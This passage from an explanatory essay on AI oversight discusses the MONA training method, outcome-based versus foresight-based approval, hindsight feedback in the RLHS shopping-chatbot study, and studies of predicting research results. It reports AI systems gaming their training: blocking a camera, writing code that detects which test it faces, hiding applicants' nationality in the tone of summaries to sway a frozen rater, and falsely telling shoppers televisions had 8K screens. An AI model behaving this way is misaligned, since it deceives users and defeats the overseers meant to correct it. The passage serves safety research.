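Their example of what would probably be lost is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled top players, who only later came to regard it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its value would not have rewarded it. Filan was less convinced, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once AlphaGo had played it. Filan also thought that people can make sense of many of the surprising openings found by Go programs by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

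Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program with ratings from a good amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected that such a program would miss some exceptional moves but could still become much better than people, because recognising a good move is easier than inventing one. Similarly, he often sees that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself.

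Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise a few steps ahead before the approval takes over. In the camera game, looking further ahead made the agent more likely to cheat, but it also helped when the ratings were unreliable. Even with very noisy ratings, Farquhar and colleagues found a lookahead length at which the agent did the task well without cheating. When they changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In a real task, though, designers won't know how many steps the shortest form of cheating takes.

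### Where its designers expect it to fail

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that fits into one step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked which test it was facing and returned the answer to that test. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs. They say designers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. They don't know how small that would have to be for an AI much more capable than people.

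An agent might also carry out a multi-step hack by chance, because each step looked best to the overseer. Or it might have acquired long-term goals of its own and take a single step now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward this, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't do it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They thought developers should first try to detect and correct cheating, and that MONA would become useful when people could no longer tell whether an AI's strategy was good.

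### When the overseer looks at the results

Farquhar and colleagues also changed where the approval came from, which is a closer test of judging actions against judging outcomes. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, and based the rating on the copy's decision. The agent still learned one step at a time, but it cheated again. It encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. Short-sighted training had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later self, but not its incentive to influence a separate model whose decision would determine its rating.

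An overseer can rate an action in several ways. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and considers whether the action would help. In a looser version, which is expected to be right more often, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. An overseer could go further and consult a better forecaster or run a simulation. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and rates the action by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

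In the post that announced the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allowed the overseer to use a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. The team later warned against this, saying that the overseer must not use a "highly accurate simulator" to see what an action will lead to and then rate the result. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the summary without learning why it would succeed.

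This warning is in tension with wanting a reflector with excellent foresight. The better the reflector's foresight, the closer an action's rating comes to the score its outcome would get, including any errors in that score.

Suppose Arthur proposes to service the flood gauge below the reservoir, and that the gauge will read half a metre too low afterwards. Hugh's rating might depend on what he can foresee like this:

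| What Hugh foresees | His rating |
|---|---|
| A routine service visit | 0.4 |
| A year in which the gauge never shows a flood | 0.9 |
| A year in which the gauge never shows a flood because it reads too low | 0 |

Hugh does worst when he can predict the reading but not the reason for it. Filan describes the same pattern. An overseer is fairly safe if they have no idea that an action will lead to a high reward, or if they understand exactly how it will, but is in danger if they expect the reward without understanding how the action leads to it. Lindner thought people would rarely be in this position when they imagine the future for themselves, but agreed that a prediction market could put them in it.

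Hugh therefore needs to foresee how a result comes about, as well as the result itself. Christiano's idealised reflector might be able to do this, since they could study the gauge for as long as they liked. A simulator that displayed only future gauge readings would not show Hugh how they came about. One that displayed everything would prevent this particular mistake, but Hugh would then have to judge a whole future, which he could get wrong in many ways.

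### Evidence in favour of hindsight

Ratings made beforehand can also go wrong because the action itself misleads the person who rates it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each chatbot could see the features of three products, which were hidden from the shopper. A larger language model played the shopper, chose what to buy and rated the advice.

When the shopper gave the rating straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell until shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the televisions had 8K screens, when none did. Liang and colleagues then showed the shopper a simulated result of the purchase before asking for the rating. This time, both satisfaction and real value rose, and the chatbot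 said that none of the televisions was suitable. In a study with human participants, chatbots trained this way also led to better purchases and more satisfied customers.

The method works because the chatbot's claims can't change what the simulation delivers. The AI therefore can't influence the forecast, much as decoupled judgement prevents it from influencing the person giving the verdict. Farquhar and colleagues reply that lying to a shopper is a single-step problem, which MONA was not meant to solve. They would rather help overseers detect such lies, because feedback based on results brings back multi-step cheating.

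The two sets of results are compatible. A shopper who sees whether the television has an 8K screen learns the fact that matters, and the chatbot can't change it. In the loan task, the outcome was a decision that the agent could influence, and the scoring rule rewarded discrimination. Hindsight is likely to help when the AI can mislead the overseer today but can't tamper with what the overseer will see later, and likely to do harm when the later evidence is easier to manipulate than the overseer's present judgement.

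### Replacing the perfect overseer

The overseer in the camera game was unrealistically good because its formula came from a program that already behaved as intended. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with one that had to learn. For each move, two simple classifiers estimated the chances that it came from a game played as intended and from a game with cheating. The move's rating was the first estimate minus the second.

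| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with the perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

Only the last row comes from new training. Heath took the others from DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training runs.

The learned overseer preserved safety only in a weak sense, because an agent that could hardly push a box into a hole had little chance to block the camera first. Heath acknowledges that the ratings may have been too poor to teach the agent anything. Training was also short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to cheat.

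Heath did not test approval that depends on achieved results and lists it as future work, so the evidence that such approval makes an agent less safe still comes mainly from the loan experiment with the frozen copy. No one has shown that safety declines steadily as approval depends more on results, which Heath describes as the conjecture to test.

### How well can people predict results?

Action-judging designs need an overseer who can tell in advance which actions are promising. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in AI research. They collected pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks.

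Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in areas they knew well. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. They also didn't agree much with one another. The average researcher sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent if all five had tossed coins.

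Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. This system was right on 64.4 percent of the same 45 pairs. The best researcher on each topic reached 60 percent, although Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on these pairs. The difference is only two correct answers. The system's 77 percent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that a model can learn to predict results. On unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about, it scored 63.6 percent.

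The training taught the model to predict results but not to explain its predictions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 51 percent to 77 percent after it learned from the results alone. When Wen and colleagues trained it to reason before answering, its accuracy stayed at about 48 percent. An overseer who relied on the more accurate version would have a good forecast but no idea what it was based on, much like someone relying on a prediction market.

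A later study narrowed this gap. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model they trained to give only the answer was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. A version that also explained its choice scored 71.35 percent, about six percentage points lower. An overseer might happily accept the lower accuracy in exchange for explanations, but a readable explanation isn't necessarily the real basis of the prediction.

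These studies measure whether someone can predict a benchmark score, which is a much narrower skill than judging whether an action is good. They also leave out the evidence an AI might present for its own proposal. They still suggest that a few minutes of expert thought, without such evidence, would be a poor source of approval for AI research. Training on many ratings could average out an overseer's random mistakes, but the agent would learn to exploit systematic ones. Wen and colleagues found that researchers often favoured mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, which suggests that some mistakes are systematic.

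People seem to be better at knowing when they can predict a result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and AI models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written prediction. The experts were right about 20 percent of the time, and the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right between 14 and 26 percent of the time.

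The experts and models also rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent however predictable they rated the result. An overseer who judges predictability as well as the experts did could approve the actions whose results they can foresee and ask for a small trial before rating the others.
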